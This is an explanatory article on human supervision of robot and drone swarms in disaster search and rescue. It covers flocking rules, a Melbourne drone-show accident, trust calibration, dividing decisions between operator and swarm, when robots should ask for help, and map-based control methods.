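# Human oversight of robot swarms, and when a swarm can be trusted to act alone

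## What a robot swarm is and what it needs people for

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate without a central controller. Each robot follows local rules, sensing its surroundings and the positions or signals of a few neighbours, and adjusting its movement to them. The idea came from the study of ants, fish and birds, and research began to grow in the early 2000s. The European SWARM-BOTS project, which ran from 2001 to 2005, built as many as 20 robots that could link together to carry things. In 2014, a Harvard group had 1,024 small robots assemble themselves into shapes.

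Researchers often propose swarms for search and rescue after a disaster. A person, called the operator, supervises the swarm. How much the operator should leave to the robots depends first on what local rules can achieve.

### From local rules to group behaviour

Flocking is the standard example of what engineers call emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that results from the robots' local rules, though nobody told any robot to produce it. In 1987 Craig Reynolds, a computer-graphics researcher, animated a flock of birds by giving every simulated bird the same rules: keep apart from neighbours that come too close, match their heading, and stay close to the group. The birds moved as a flock without a leader.

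On a drone, each rule becomes a small calculation that the flight computer repeats throughout the flight. *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues, 2026) keeps drones apart by pushing each one away from any neighbour inside a safety radius r. At distance d the push is proportional to (1/d − 1/r)², and beyond r it is zero. If r is 2 metres, the push from a neighbour half a metre away is nine times as strong as the push from one 1 metre away (2.25 compared with 0.25).

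The other two rules were enough to fly ten real quadcopters as a flock outdoors, as Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*. Each drone reacted to only two neighbours. One setting controlled how strongly it turned to match their heading, and another controlled how strongly it turned towards them, which also governed the spacing. With weak alignment, the drones stayed loosely grouped but pointed in all directions. With stronger alignment, they flew together on one heading. The transition between these behaviours was sharp, and the group reacted most readily to an intruding drone near that transition.

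That switch came at an alignment setting of 0.05 to 0.075 in simulation, but at 0.1 to 0.2 outdoors. Verdoucq and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to their simplified model of how the drones fly. When they doubled the simulated swarm to 20, the drones also needed much stronger alignment to fly with the same degree of order. So a supervisor who adds ten drones to a working swarm and changes nothing else may get a different group behaviour, even though every drone still follows its rules correctly.

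### Central planners and scripted shows

The main alternative to a swarm is a central computer that directs every robot. Warehouses work this way, with one planner routing hundreds of mobile robots. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) compares the two approaches. A central planner can find near-optimal routes, and engineers can check its plans against a formal specification, but it can break down when radio links are overloaded or fail. A swarm keeps working when links are lost, but its behaviour is harder to verify because it arises from interactions among the robots. Designers also rarely equip swarms to use information about the whole scene, even when it is available.

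Zhou and Hunt would like robots to follow a central plan while conditions allow and fall back on local rules when, for example, a subgroup passes out of radio range or the operator becomes unavailable. They have shown this switch only in simulation, and only when the planning computer was overloaded. Still, a rescue team would probably want a system like this, in which "swarm" describes how the robots are coordinating at a given moment.

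Drone light shows work quite differently from swarms, though they look like swarms and are often called that. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), an accident report from Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, describes the method. Before the show, the crew loads each aircraft with its own list of timed waypoints and light changes, which it then follows. The aircraft fly as close as about 1.5 metres apart and have no sensors for avoiding each other, so safety depends on every aircraft being in the right place at the right second.

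That assumption failed over Melbourne's Victoria Harbour in July 2023. The drones had a wind limit of 8 metres per second, and the wind reached more than twice that. They drifted out of position and collided, and 427 of the 500 ended up in the water. In May 2026, almost 90 drones fell out of a thousand-drone show in Sydney. Mejias and Roberts (2026) report in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* that the failure was blamed on radio interference. In Melbourne, flocking drones would have reacted to a neighbour blown off course, but they would have been no better at withstanding the wind. A swarm can therefore fail in a gale too, and its failure would be less predictable.

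### What a swarm offers a search

The first attraction of a swarm is coverage, since more drones can look in more places at once. Giacomossi and colleagues simulated a search for one hidden target by two, four and eight small drones, with 100 runs of each. The mean time to find and confirm the target fell from 721 seconds to 414 and then 223. Eight drones were therefore a bit over three times as fast as two, though together they flew 21% further. The standard deviation for eight drones was 190 seconds, nearly as large as the mean, so a single search could take much more or less time than the average.

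The same experiment tested the second attraction, tolerance of lost robots. The drones divided the ground by auction. Each bid according to its distance from an unsearched square, and the lowest bid won. When a drone failed, its squares were auctioned again. With one of eight drones lost early in the flight, the swarm still found the target in 97% of runs. With two lost, it succeeded in 93%, but the mean time rose to 382 seconds. This is a mild case of degradation, the loss of ability in some of the robots through damage, worn sensors or lost links. It was also easy to handle, because each failed drone was plainly out of action. A drone with a fogged camera that kept marking streets as searched would be much harder to handle.

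Third, a swarm should have no single point of failure. The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Giacomossi and colleagues object to central control on these grounds, but a central program settled the auctions in their simulation, replacing the messages that real drones would send each other. Nearly every drone bid in nearly every auction, so information reached the whole group, which may not happen behind concrete walls. The researchers acknowledge that radio delays and lost packets could slow the handover and leave drones with conflicting information about what the group has searched. The search area was also only 12 metres by 12.

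### The flooded town

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. A river has flooded a town, and one operator oversees 20 drones searching 10 square kilometres of it for stranded people, an area about 70,000 times that of the simulated search. The operator works from a dry car park in the middle of town, where two helpers change the drones' batteries.

Each drone's share is half a square kilometre. If its camera covers a strip 40 metres wide and it flies at 8 metres per second, it has to fly 12.5 kilometres, which takes 26 minutes without turns. The 725-gram show quadcopters in Melbourne had a show time of 16 to 18 minutes and could hover for about 26 at most. Search drones would be bigger and might last longer, but 20 usable minutes, or 9.6 kilometres of flight, is a sensible planning figure. A drone whose sector lies 2 kilometres from the car park uses 4 of those kilometres flying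 out and back, so it needs three batteries and some 50 minutes in the air to cover its share once. At most moments, then, part of the swarm is flying back or on the ground, and the rest have to adjust for the gaps. Local rules handle this well, whereas no person could sensibly reassign streets among 20 drones every few minutes while also looking at what the cameras find.

However, a drone's sensors miss much of what matters in the town. A drone searching behind the church may be in contact with two neighbours but with none of the drones across the river, so it has no map of the whole search. It also receives no reports from the other teams, so drones keep circling back to the warm roof of the primary school an hour after a boat crew evacuated it. If staff at a care home then call to say that the ground floor is flooding, the priorities change. The drones' rules would still be working as designed,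 but the nearest drones would go on finishing their streets in the order those rules produce.

Real operations involve a lot of this kind of information. During the July 2026 floods in Guangxi, in southern China, local authorities deployed more than 8,300 rescuers and 5,700 boats, according to Xinhua's *Drones forge aerial lifeline for flood-hit villages in south China* (2026). Each boat crew learns things that bear on where to look next. When two hikers went missing in Australia's Snowy Mountains that June, the search began because they had failed to turn up at a rendezvous point (Fire and Rescue NSW, 2026). Police knew that, and a drone could not have found it out from the air. The operator helps a swarm mainly by giving it such knowledge and judging what it changes.

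### Who decides, and who trusts what

A swarm can take any given action under one of three arrangements. With the operator in the loop, the swarm waits for approval, so it does not act if the operator is looking away. With the operator on the loop, the swarm acts unless the operator, who is watching, stops it. A swarm acts alone when it takes the action with no person able or expected to step in first.

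The labels apply to individual actions, so one swarm can have all three at once. In the flooded town, a drone that swerves to miss another acts alone, because no one could approve the move in time. The swarm might reassign a failed drone's streets with the operator on the loop, but need the operator's approval before abandoning a whole district. The University of Southampton's *Trustworthy human-swarm partnerships in extreme environments* describes a research project in which software estimated the state of the swarm and recommended control actions to a human operator. That operator is in the loop if the swarm waits for their decision.

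An operator on the loop is useful only to the extent that they can notice a problem and act on it. In Melbourne, 45 aircraft were showing errors 15 seconds after the first one took off. The pilot's first command to hold position failed because the pilot had not selected any aircraft to send it to. The second went through five seconds later, a little over a minute after those first errors. About a minute after that, the ground station had lost contact with almost 400 aircraft. The ground station had been displaying the wind speed all along, but the pilot did not know it could, and the software gave no alert.

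That accident also helps to separate three words that everyday speech runs together:

- Trust is the operator's attitude that the swarm will help reach the goal when the outcome is uncertain.
- Trustworthiness is how well the swarm in fact does what people rely on it to do, under stated conditions.
- Reliance is what the operator does: accepting the swarm's choice, or leaving it to work.

The show aircraft were not strictly a swarm, but the distinction still applies. They could be assumed trustworthy only in wind of up to 8 metres per second. Before the launch, the pilot pointed out that the crew had measured wind only at ground level and had not tested for gusts at show height. This doubt limited the pilot's trust in the aircraft, but the pilot launched anyway, and ATSB found that the pilot was probably under pressure to go ahead. The pilot's reliance on the aircraft therefore exceeded the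 pilot's trust in them. Because an operator may fly drones without fully trusting them, researchers also ask operators directly how far they trust a swarm.

An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the swarm is. Overtrust is more trust than the swarm merits, and undertrust is less. An overtrusting operator in the flooded town marks a street as clear because the drones reported nobody there, though their cameras cannot see into attics. An undertrusting operator sends a boat to recheck streets that the drones searched well, which makes the boat unavailable elsewhere.

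### Rescue practice in 2026

Drones are now routine in rescue work, and people fly most of them. In Norway, volunteers fly drones in almost all search and rescue operations, and the Red Cross took part in nearly 1,500 searches with drones in 2025, according to *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg* (Trong-Johansen and Huse, 2026). The volunteers search with infrared cameras. In the Snowy Mountains, a single drone, sent out with its operator, found the two hikers as it was getting dark. Its AI software spotted them in the bush and its thermal camera confirmed the sighting, so software already does some of the searching when there is one drone.

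During the Guangxi floods, more than 300 volunteer pilots gathered in one city, Hengzhou, to deliver supplies with agricultural drones. A worker at the scene told Xinhua that a cargo drone could carry about 100 kilograms in three or four minutes to places where a boat's round trip took two to three hours. These drones were not a swarm, because each one needed its own trained pilot. A swarm is supposed to remove that need by putting many drones under one operator.

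Some drones have also begun to carry people out of danger. A heavy-lift drone hoisted a trapped truck driver from the Guangxi floodwater, although the drone maker DJI says its aircraft should not airlift people, as Chen (2026) reports in *Viral photos of heavy-duty drones rescuing China's flood victims spark debate*. Newdick (2026), in *Aerial Drones Appear To Be Picking Up Wounded Off The Battlefield*, describes October footage from Ukraine that showed a six-rotor drone pulling out a wounded soldier. At sea, a US Navy drone boat picked up two Army aviators near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026 and took them to where a helicopter could lift them out. Military officials called it their first rescue by a sea drone, according to AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push*. The boat's makers sell it as an autonomous vessel, but an operator piloted it remotely during this rescue.

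Each of these rescues used a single machine. Searches of news and research in late 2026 found no real rescue by a swarm, though a small local success might have gone unreported. *SwarmNxt* (2026), which presents an open-source kit for building drone swarms, still describes fully autonomous swarm operation in search and rescue as an active area of research, citing practical obstacles such as configuring, synchronising and maintaining many vehicles at once. Swarms have flown outdoors in research trials, including one with about 100 robots under a single operator. But most of the evidence on supervising them comes from simulations and volunteers at screens, so a rescue service that buys a swarm today would be among the first to learn how it behaves when lives are at stake.

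## Dividing decisions between the swarm and the operator

Before launching a swarm at a flood, a team has to go through the decisions one by one and settle which ones the robots make, which ones the operator makes, and what happens if the operator does not answer. *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems* (Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) notes that drone swarms today mostly keep a human in the loop. But one operator cannot approve everything that 20 drones do, so the robots have to make some decisions themselves.

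### Listing and sorting the decisions

The team can start by walking through the mission from launch to packing up and listing every point where the swarm could do one thing or another. Decisions that follow a failure are easy to forget. The team can check its list against *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 361 published requirements for human-robot teams into six groups. Its examples include a robot that goes into a safe mode when it fails and a person who authorises the restart.

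Four questions then help to place each decision:

- How long can it wait, compared with the time a busy operator needs to answer?
- Can someone reverse it, and at what price?
- Who has the information that settles it?
- Who bears the cost if it is wrong?

For the flooded town, the answers might look like this:

| Decision | Time available | Reversible? | Who has the information | Who bears an error | Starting arrangement |
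|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve to miss another drone | Under a second | No | The drones | People below | Swarm acts alone |
| Share out a failed drone's streets | A few minutes | Yes | The drones | The search, in lost time | Operator on the loop |
| Send a group to another district | A few minutes | Yes, for the price of a battery | Mostly the operator | People in the district that waits | Swarm asks, with a time limit |
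| Mark a street as clear | Up to an hour | Not once boats have skipped it | Both | People still inside | Operator in the loop |
| Abandon a district | Up to an hour | Partly | Mostly the operator | People still there | Operator in the loop |

The swarm can make the decisions in the first two rows itself, since the drones have what they need and an operator would only slow them down. Marking a street as clear is better left to the operator, because it can wait and a mistake could mean that the people in the attic are not rescued.

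Some decisions call for the operator's approval but leave no time to ask for it. For example, a drone with a failing battery has to land within a minute, and the landing is irreversible and could hurt someone. Here the operator can decide before launch, by marking safe landing areas on the map. Other decisions can be split between the swarm and the operator. The swarm could mark a street "searched once, nobody seen" on its own authority, while only the operator could change that to "clear".

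### Four functions within one decision

The team can also automate different parts of a single decision to different degrees. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can run at any level from fully manual to fully automatic. For choosing an action, one of these levels puts the operator in the loop, and the next level up puts them on the loop by giving them a limited time to veto.

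In the street example, drones can film without supervision, and software can pick out the warm shapes. The operator's only task is to decide whether anyone is there, and the map then updates automatically. The Southampton project described earlier divided the work in a similar way. For drone swarms, Özcan and colleagues propose decision support based on rules an operator can read, such as postponing a task when the risk is high and the priority is low. They have not yet tested it with operators.

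Under this division, an operator's approval protects people only if the software's analysis passes on the right cases. If the software discards 19 of every 20 images, and one of the discarded images shows a hand at a skylight, the operator never gets to decide whether to respond. A team that leaves the final decision to a person still has to check samples of what the software discards.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, and they warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. It is doubtful whether such models can predict how well a particular division will work. Jamieson and Skraaning report that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, human-factors models had been of little use for predicting performance. A rescue team can use the four functions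 as a checklist, but it should test the resulting division in an exercise with its own operators.

### When the swarm should ask

Some decisions can wait a little, and the team needs to know how long. Suppose four drones have finished their streets and could move on to either of two districts. The swarm can choose by its own rules, or the drones can hover until the operator, who has been listening to the boat crews, chooses for them.

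Let p be the chance that the swarm chooses rightly and h the chance that the operator does, and let C be the cost of an error. If the swarm chooses for itself, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it asks, the expected cost of an error is (1 − h)C, but the drones also wait t minutes at a cost of c per minute. Asking is cheaper when

(1 − h)C + ct < (1 − p)C,

which rearranges to

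**(h − p)C > ct.**

The left side is the value of the operator's better judgement, and the right side is the price of waiting for it.

In a hypothetical example, losses are measured in minutes of the group's flying time. A wrong choice wastes one battery, or 20 usable minutes, so C = 20. Each minute of hovering wastes one minute, so c = 1. If p = 0.80 and h = 0.95, the operator's answer is worth (0.95 − 0.80) × 20 = 3 minutes, so asking is worthwhile only if the answer comes within 3 minutes.

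The wait t runs until the drones have an answer they can use, so it includes any time the request spends unnoticed or in a queue. *Respect Your Emotion* (2019) models robots that can either accept their own detection or request a human check, which is more accurate but uses more resources. One person answers the requests in turn. If each answer takes a minute and three requests are ahead in the queue, our swarm gets its answer after 4 minutes and would have done better to choose for itself. How quickly such queues build up depends on the operator's workload, which is discussed later. If the operator knows no more than the drones do, h − p is zero or less, and asking never helps, however fast the reply.

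Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, worked out a similar rule for a robot arm that has failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person first. The right repair carries a penalty of 1 unit, the wrong one carries 10 more, and asking a question carries 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. After an unhelpful answer, the robot acts on its own diagnosis.

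If that diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the average loss is 7.0 from acting and 5.4 from asking, so the robot should ask. At 80%, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The break-even is about 59%. This is the same rule as above, with the penalty for asking, 3, in place of ct and with h equal to 0.80 + 0.15p, because an unhelpful answer leaves the robot with its own chance of being right. The break-even depends heavily on the penalty for asking. With a penalty of 1, the robot should ask unless it is more than 82% accurate, and with a penalty of 10 it should never ask.

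### Where the rule can mislead

The swarm's accuracy, p, is probably the hardest number to estimate accurately. In the flood example, an error of 10 percentage points in p changes the break-even wait by 2 minutes. The drones should wait up to 5 minutes for an answer if p is really 0.70, but only up to 1 minute if it is 0.90.

The software's stated confidence can be used for p only if it tracks accuracy. *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (2021) describes an earlier system that depended on this, in which the robot gave up autonomy whenever its self-confidence dropped. Pathak and Krishna checked whether confidence tracked accuracy in six open vision-language models, which are AI models that answer questions about images. They tested the models on simulated failures whose causes they had set themselves.

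One model reported a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp, and another always reported 100, even when it answered "cannot be determined". Moving that option from last to first in the list cut one model's refusals on failed grasps from 100% to between 3% and 6%. None of the six models changed how often it asked questions when the penalty for asking changed. These models were fairly small, and larger ones may do better. Even so, a team should estimate p from test flights in conditions like those of the mission.

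The same experiments suggest that a robot could save the operator's time by checking another kind of sensor data before asking for help. A classifier using the arm's force sensors correctly identified the cause of 99% of failed grasps, compared with 55% for the best image classifier. When Pathak and Krishna gave the force readings to the six models as a few lines of text, four of them did better than always guessing the most common cause, which none had done with images. A drone that is unsure about a warm shape on a roof could likewise make a second pass from another angle before asking the operator.

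The operator's overall accuracy can also be misleading, because the swarm may ask mostly about unusual cases. Suppose it asks mostly when rain has blurred the thermal images. The operator sees the same blurred images, and in those cases p might be 0.70 and h only 0.75. An answer is then worth 1 minute instead of 3, even if the operator is right 95% of the time over the whole mission. If the screen also shows the swarm's recommendation, the operator may go along with it and repeat the swarm's mistakes. In these cases, a report from a boat crew is worth much more than a second look at the same images.

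Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, took seriously the possibility that human help achieves little. They trained a policy on simulated missions, rewarding requests that led to progress and penalising needless ones. Then 20 people, mostly novices, supervised a real four-legged robot exploring outdoors. Each did three 10-minute sessions while also checking objects that the robot had detected:

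| | No alerts | Simple alarm | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The simple alarm went off when the robot stopped moving or stopped covering new ground. The learned policy performed better and issued fewer alerts, though more than a third of them were still unproductive. Workload was lower with either kind of alert than with none, and participants said they no longer had to keep watching the robot. But the study used only one robot, and Jiang and colleagues leave the case where several robots need one person's attention at once to future work.

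Each alert also interrupts the operator, and people can need up to 7 seconds to get back into a task, according to research cited in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018). At that rate, 17 alerts would use up nearly 2 of the 10 minutes. The rule above leaves out this recovery time, so a team should add it to ct.

The swarm must then interpret the operator's reply correctly. In Pathak and Krishna's tests, a simulated helper at first named the cause in the same words as the list of options. When the helper described it more as a bystander might ("it kept sliding right out of the fingers"), accuracy fell from 77–79% to 48–54% for two of the four models. For a swarm, a few labelled buttons are safer than free text, and an answer should count as right in h only if the swarm also acts on it correctly.

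Some losses do not belong in this calculation. The example treats a wrong choice as a loss of 20 minutes of flying, but one of the two districts may have somebody on a roof with the water rising. Raising C to 2,000 does not solve the problem, because the drones should then hover for up to 300 minutes waiting for an answer. That is absurd, since the danger that makes the error so serious also makes every minute of waiting serious. The harm from delay can also change from one minute to the next. A drone with 4 minutes of battery left loses little by waiting 3 minutes, but if it waits 5, it runs out of power before it can act.

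It is better to exclude such actions from the calculation beforehand. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a system of software assistants in which users could set constraints that barred an assistant from a particular action or left a certain decision to the user. A rescue team could likewise forbid drones to descend over a boat and require approval before the swarm abandons a district, regardless of the calculated result. Legal limits will add further prohibitions.

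### Fixed division or mixed initiative

The simplest plan is to keep the same division of decisions throughout the mission, so that everyone knows who decides what and the team can rehearse it. But a fixed division can't adapt when the mission changes. Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues point out that giving a swarm too little autonomy overloads the operator, while giving it too much leaves the operator with so little to do that they lose track of the situation. An operator who approves every move between districts may cope well for an hour, then fall behind when a care home calls for help.

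Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, sort flexible ways of dividing control by who starts a change in the division. In an adaptable system, the operator starts it, which keeps authority with a person but adds to their work when they are already busy. An operator who has watched the swarm succeed for an hour may also fail to notice that it has begun to go wrong. In an adaptive system, the software starts the change, which spares the operator the work but takes away that authority. In a mixed-initiative system, either can start it, and control passes between operator and swarm during the mission.

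Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, let both the operator and software switch a robot's control mode in two experiments modelled on disaster response. In one mode, the operator drove the robot with a joypad. In the other, the operator clicked on a destination and the robot navigated there itself. The software could switch modes based on how well the robot was doing. With a simulated robot, people navigated better than when only they could switch modes. They also did better at a second task, mentally rotating 3D objects, and had a lower workload. With a real robot, however, the operator and the software came into conflict over control.

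This could happen with a swarm if the operator pulls three drones off their streets to look at the care home. The software detects that coverage is falling and sends them back, so the operator pulls them away again. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, 2022) describes software that reduced such conflicts by using information about the operator's state and intentions, and by ranking the possible reasons for a switch by how critical they were. In a simulated disaster, the robot also had fewer collisions with this software than with Chiou and colleagues' software. A cruder version for the flooded town would follow the operator's command until the operator releases it, except when a drone has to avoid a collision.

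People also sometimes take control for poor reasons. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, asked operators about their decisions in 16 search missions with real robots, adapted from an American competition in underground search. One had stepped in because time was running out, another reported panic, and one mentioned being in a worse mood than the day before. But an operator also described a narrow zigzag corridor that a robot could have got through with a single waypoint at the far end.

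For a first deployment, a mostly fixed division looks safer. The operator can take over any group of drones, and the software can send requests or recommendations but cannot take back control. The gains from mixed initiative are promising, but they came from a simulation with one robot, and problems appeared once a real robot was used.

### What should trigger a handover

Software that starts or suggests a handover needs something to go on. Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues gathered the measures that earlier researchers had used and sorted them into a framework called MICAH, after its five groups:

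- **Mission performance:** how far the mission has got and at what cost, such as streets searched in the last ten minutes.
- **Interaction:** how much the operator's interventions achieve for the time they take.
- **Complexity of the mission:** how much mental work the task, the screen and the swarm demand.
- **Automation level:** how well the swarm does when nobody attends to it. Stragglers and groups that have split off are warning signs.
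- **Human cognitive state:** whether the operator is overloaded, tired or losing focus.

One example is a swarm that patrols a set of checkpoints and has to revisit each within a fixed time. The operator steers one or more robots directly, and the number under direct control determines how autonomous the swarm is. Late visits alone would not show whether to raise or lower that number, which is a reason to monitor the operator as well as the mission. The swarm should take back some robots if the operator is struggling to steer five at once, but the operator should take over more if the robots are stuck and the operator has time to spare.

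MICAH synthesises earlier research and does not include a tested way to turn its five groups of indicators into a decision. Hussein and Abbass acknowledge that researchers do not understand well how to combine the indicators, and adding more can worsen performance. In an air traffic control study they cite, people performed better when the software estimated their workload from brain signals alone than when it also used task complexity. A rescue team working in a car park in the rain is unlikely to wear brain sensors, so it would have to rely on rougher signs, such as the number of unanswered requests and how long the last answer took.

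Hussein and Abbass also list handing a task back to the operator as an open problem. An operator who has not been following a district has to find out what happened there before deciding anything, and a swarm in difficulty hands over at the worst time for catching up. The request should therefore come with a short status report saying where the drones are, what they have searched, and what they will do next if nobody answers.

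### When no answer comes

Every request to the operator needs a time limit and a default action for when it expires. Scerri and colleagues learned this from Electric Elves, a system at the University of Southern California in which software assistants rescheduled meetings and did other chores for a research group. In their first design, an assistant either made the decision itself or asked its user and waited. This failed badly because a user who did not reply could hold up everyone else in the meeting, while an assistant that acted with too little information could make a serious mistake.

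Their solution was to have each assistant plan a sequence of steps. For example, an assistant might try to decide for itself, then tell the others that the meeting will start late, and then ask its user. The delay inconveniences the others, but it allows more time to make a better decision. The group used the system for more than six months, and assistants often handed over a decision several times because someone had not responded.

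The four drones in the flooded town could use a similar sequence. They ask the operator which of the two districts to go to, and search the streets between them while they wait. If that halves the loss from waiting, c falls to 0.5 and they can wait 6 minutes instead of 3. If the operator still hasn't answered, they choose a district and report their choice. The swarm is then acting alone, even if the plan assigns the decision to the operator.

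The time limit should depend on how much longer an answer will take, not on how long the swarm has already waited, so it may differ from the break-even wait. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine requests in ten get an answer within a minute and the tenth gets none because the link is down. After one silent minute no answer is coming, and hovering for another two would only waste battery. A team should time real answers during exercises and set the limit at the point where, if no answer has come, waiting longer will probably do more harm than the answer would do good.

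An operator on the loop also has limited time to respond. The Melbourne pilot needed over a minute to get a command through, so a swarm that gave the pilot 10 seconds to object would in practice have been acting alone.

The swarm's default action should depend on whether it can be reversed. The swarm can go ahead with its own choice of district, because the drones can turn back. It should leave a street marked as unconfirmed until someone confirms that it is clear. A drone can hold position only while its battery lasts and the wind allows, so a default of holding position needs a second step, such as flying back to the car park when the battery reaches its reserve.

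A swarm has no central controller to enforce any of this. All four drones have to apply the same default at the same moment, or the group will split up. They also need a rule for late answers. If the group is halfway to the eastern district when the operator presses "west", the screen should show where the drones are and require confirmation, because going west now takes more battery than it would have when the operator was first asked.

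## Giving the swarm the overview its robots lack

When the care home in the flooded town calls for help, the operator must turn that news into input that the robots can act on using their local rules. The operator must do the same with news of a closed bridge, a forecast of stronger wind from three o'clock, or a street that a boat crew has already evacuated. According to *A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026), an operator can also change the mission's aims and take responsibility for risky decisions.

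The operator also lacks some information. The screen shows each drone's last report, but a drone behind the church may have turned back or crashed since sending it. The screen may not show the cable that another drone has just swerved around, or the gusts at flying height. A phone report can also be wrong, for example if the care home has two buildings and only one is near the river. The drones therefore need some freedom to react to what they sense, and the operator needs a way to find out when a report is wrong.

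### Switching behaviours and marking the map

The operator can switch a group of drones from one behaviour to another, for example from spreading out over the streets to gathering at a point. The drones already carry the programs for these behaviours, so the command is short and puts little load on the radio link. But the operator has to predict how each behaviour will turn out in this town, and a poor choice misdirects the whole group at once.

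The effect of changing a setting within the current behaviour is harder to predict because, as Barca points out, a setting affects the group only indirectly, through how the robots interact with each other and their surroundings. If wind is coming, for example, the operator might double the distance that drones keep from each other, which could put some out of their neighbours' radio range. In the flock of ten quadcopters described earlier, a small change in alignment turned a loose crowd into a group on one heading. A team should try out settings before the mission and give the operator a few tested presets.

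The operator can instead mark the map, drawing a circle around the care home to attract drones or around a power line to repel them. Any drone that comes within range of the mark responds to it, so one mark works for any number of drones, and the operator doesn't need to know where they are. Barca cites a simulation in which operators steered up to 50,000 drones with virtual pheromones, digital marks modelled on the scent trails of ants. However, a mark also affects drones that the operator wanted to leave alone, and it can keep attracting drones after it is no longer needed, though an expiry time helps with this.

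In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues compared two ways of controlling a swarm with 32 volunteers, who guided simulated robots to collect information scattered over a map. Some volunteers selected robots and switched their behaviour. Others placed beacons that switched the behaviour of every robot nearby. With 100 robots, volunteers who selected robots scored 779 on average, and those who used beacons scored 627. Each beacon changed the behaviour of about 30 robots, compared with 10 for each selection, and volunteers whose beacons affected more robots tended to score lower. Scores also fell as the swarm grew from 50 to 200 robots, and fell faster with beacons.

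A simple program that moved the robots at random, and stopped them wherever they detected information, scored 847 with no human help. Its advantage came from open ground. On maps with obstacles it scored 695, while volunteers who selected robots scored 719. So an operator may add little when drones search open fields, and more when they search among buildings. The volunteers in this study, though, had no phone reports or other outside knowledge to contribute.

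### Leaders and prepared plays

An operator who needs finer control can steer one or two drones and let the others follow using their ordinary flocking rules. In one experiment that Barca describes, a person guided six small quadcopters by steering a leader, and the group temporarily left the commanded path to avoid an obstacle.

Leading suits a short, awkward task, such as taking four drones through a gap between tower blocks. It takes a lot of attention, because the operator is flying the lead drone while the other 16 go unwatched. If the leader loses its link or flies too fast for the others, they may stop, scatter or follow it somewhere useless, so they need a rule for carrying on without it. Barca adds that an attacker could target the leaders.

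A play is a prepared combination of behaviours that the operator calls by name, as a sports team does. This moves most of the work from the mission to the preparation. A "check building" play for the flooded town might send the four nearest drones with at least 10 minutes of battery. Two would film the windows from different sides, one would search the surrounding streets, and one would stay high to relay messages. The operator would choose only the building and the start time.

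The drones then work out the details among themselves, which works only if each behaviour in the play is reliable. Somebody also has to write and test the plays beforehand. Plays typically fail when none of them fits the situation. If the care home has a glass roof that confuses the thermal cameras, "check building" may run exactly as designed and still find nobody. One operator used plays to control about 100 robots in the field trial discussed later under workload.

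### Joining the swarm's decision

The methods so far treat the operator as someone outside the swarm who sends it orders. Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming*, made the operator one more member, who exchanges information with whichever drones are nearby. Their method works as follows:

1. Each drone divides the search area into a grid of 40 by 40 squares and keeps two maps of it. The belief map records where the disaster is. The confidence map records how sure the drone is about each square.
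2. When a drone flies over a square, it updates its belief and sets its confidence there to 1. Confidence then fades with time, because the situation may have changed.
3. When two drones come within range, they combine their maps square by square.
4. Each drone flies towards squares with low confidence, so the group spreads into areas it has not seen recently.
5. The operator holds the same two maps. Lowering the confidence of a square attracts drones to it, and raising it repels them. Nearby drones pick up the change and pass it on.

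In step 3, a drone whose confidence in a square is cᵢ meets a neighbour whose confidence is cⱼ. Its new confidence is a weighted average:

**c = (φρᵢcᵢ + (1 − φ)ρⱼcⱼ) / (φρᵢ + (1 − φ)ρⱼ)**

Here ρ is the reliability of each source and φ is the weight that a drone gives to its own map. Divband Soorati and colleagues set φ to 0.5 and both reliabilities to 1, which makes this a plain average. (Their printed formula divides by ρᵢ + ρⱼ, which would halve the result at those settings, but their text describes a mean.)

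Averaging alone would soon remove most of a command's effect. If the operator sets the care home's square to 0, a drone with a confidence of 0.9 that receives the change averages the two values to 0.45. After it meets two more drones that still have 0.9, its value is back to 0.79, and the care home no longer attracts it much. The method therefore locks the operator's commands. Drones copy any value beyond an upper or lower threshold instead of averaging it, until it returns to the normal range. The formula checks the upper threshold first, so if one drone has "avoid" for a square and another has "explore", both end up with "avoid".

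In simulations with 15 drones, a command took 100 to 200 of the 1,000 time steps to strongly affect the whole swarm. Before the command reached them, some drones flew through areas the operator had closed. A command that spreads from drone to drone is therefore too slow for a no-fly zone around a rescue helicopter. The team should load known no-fly zones onto every drone before launch and broadcast new ones directly.

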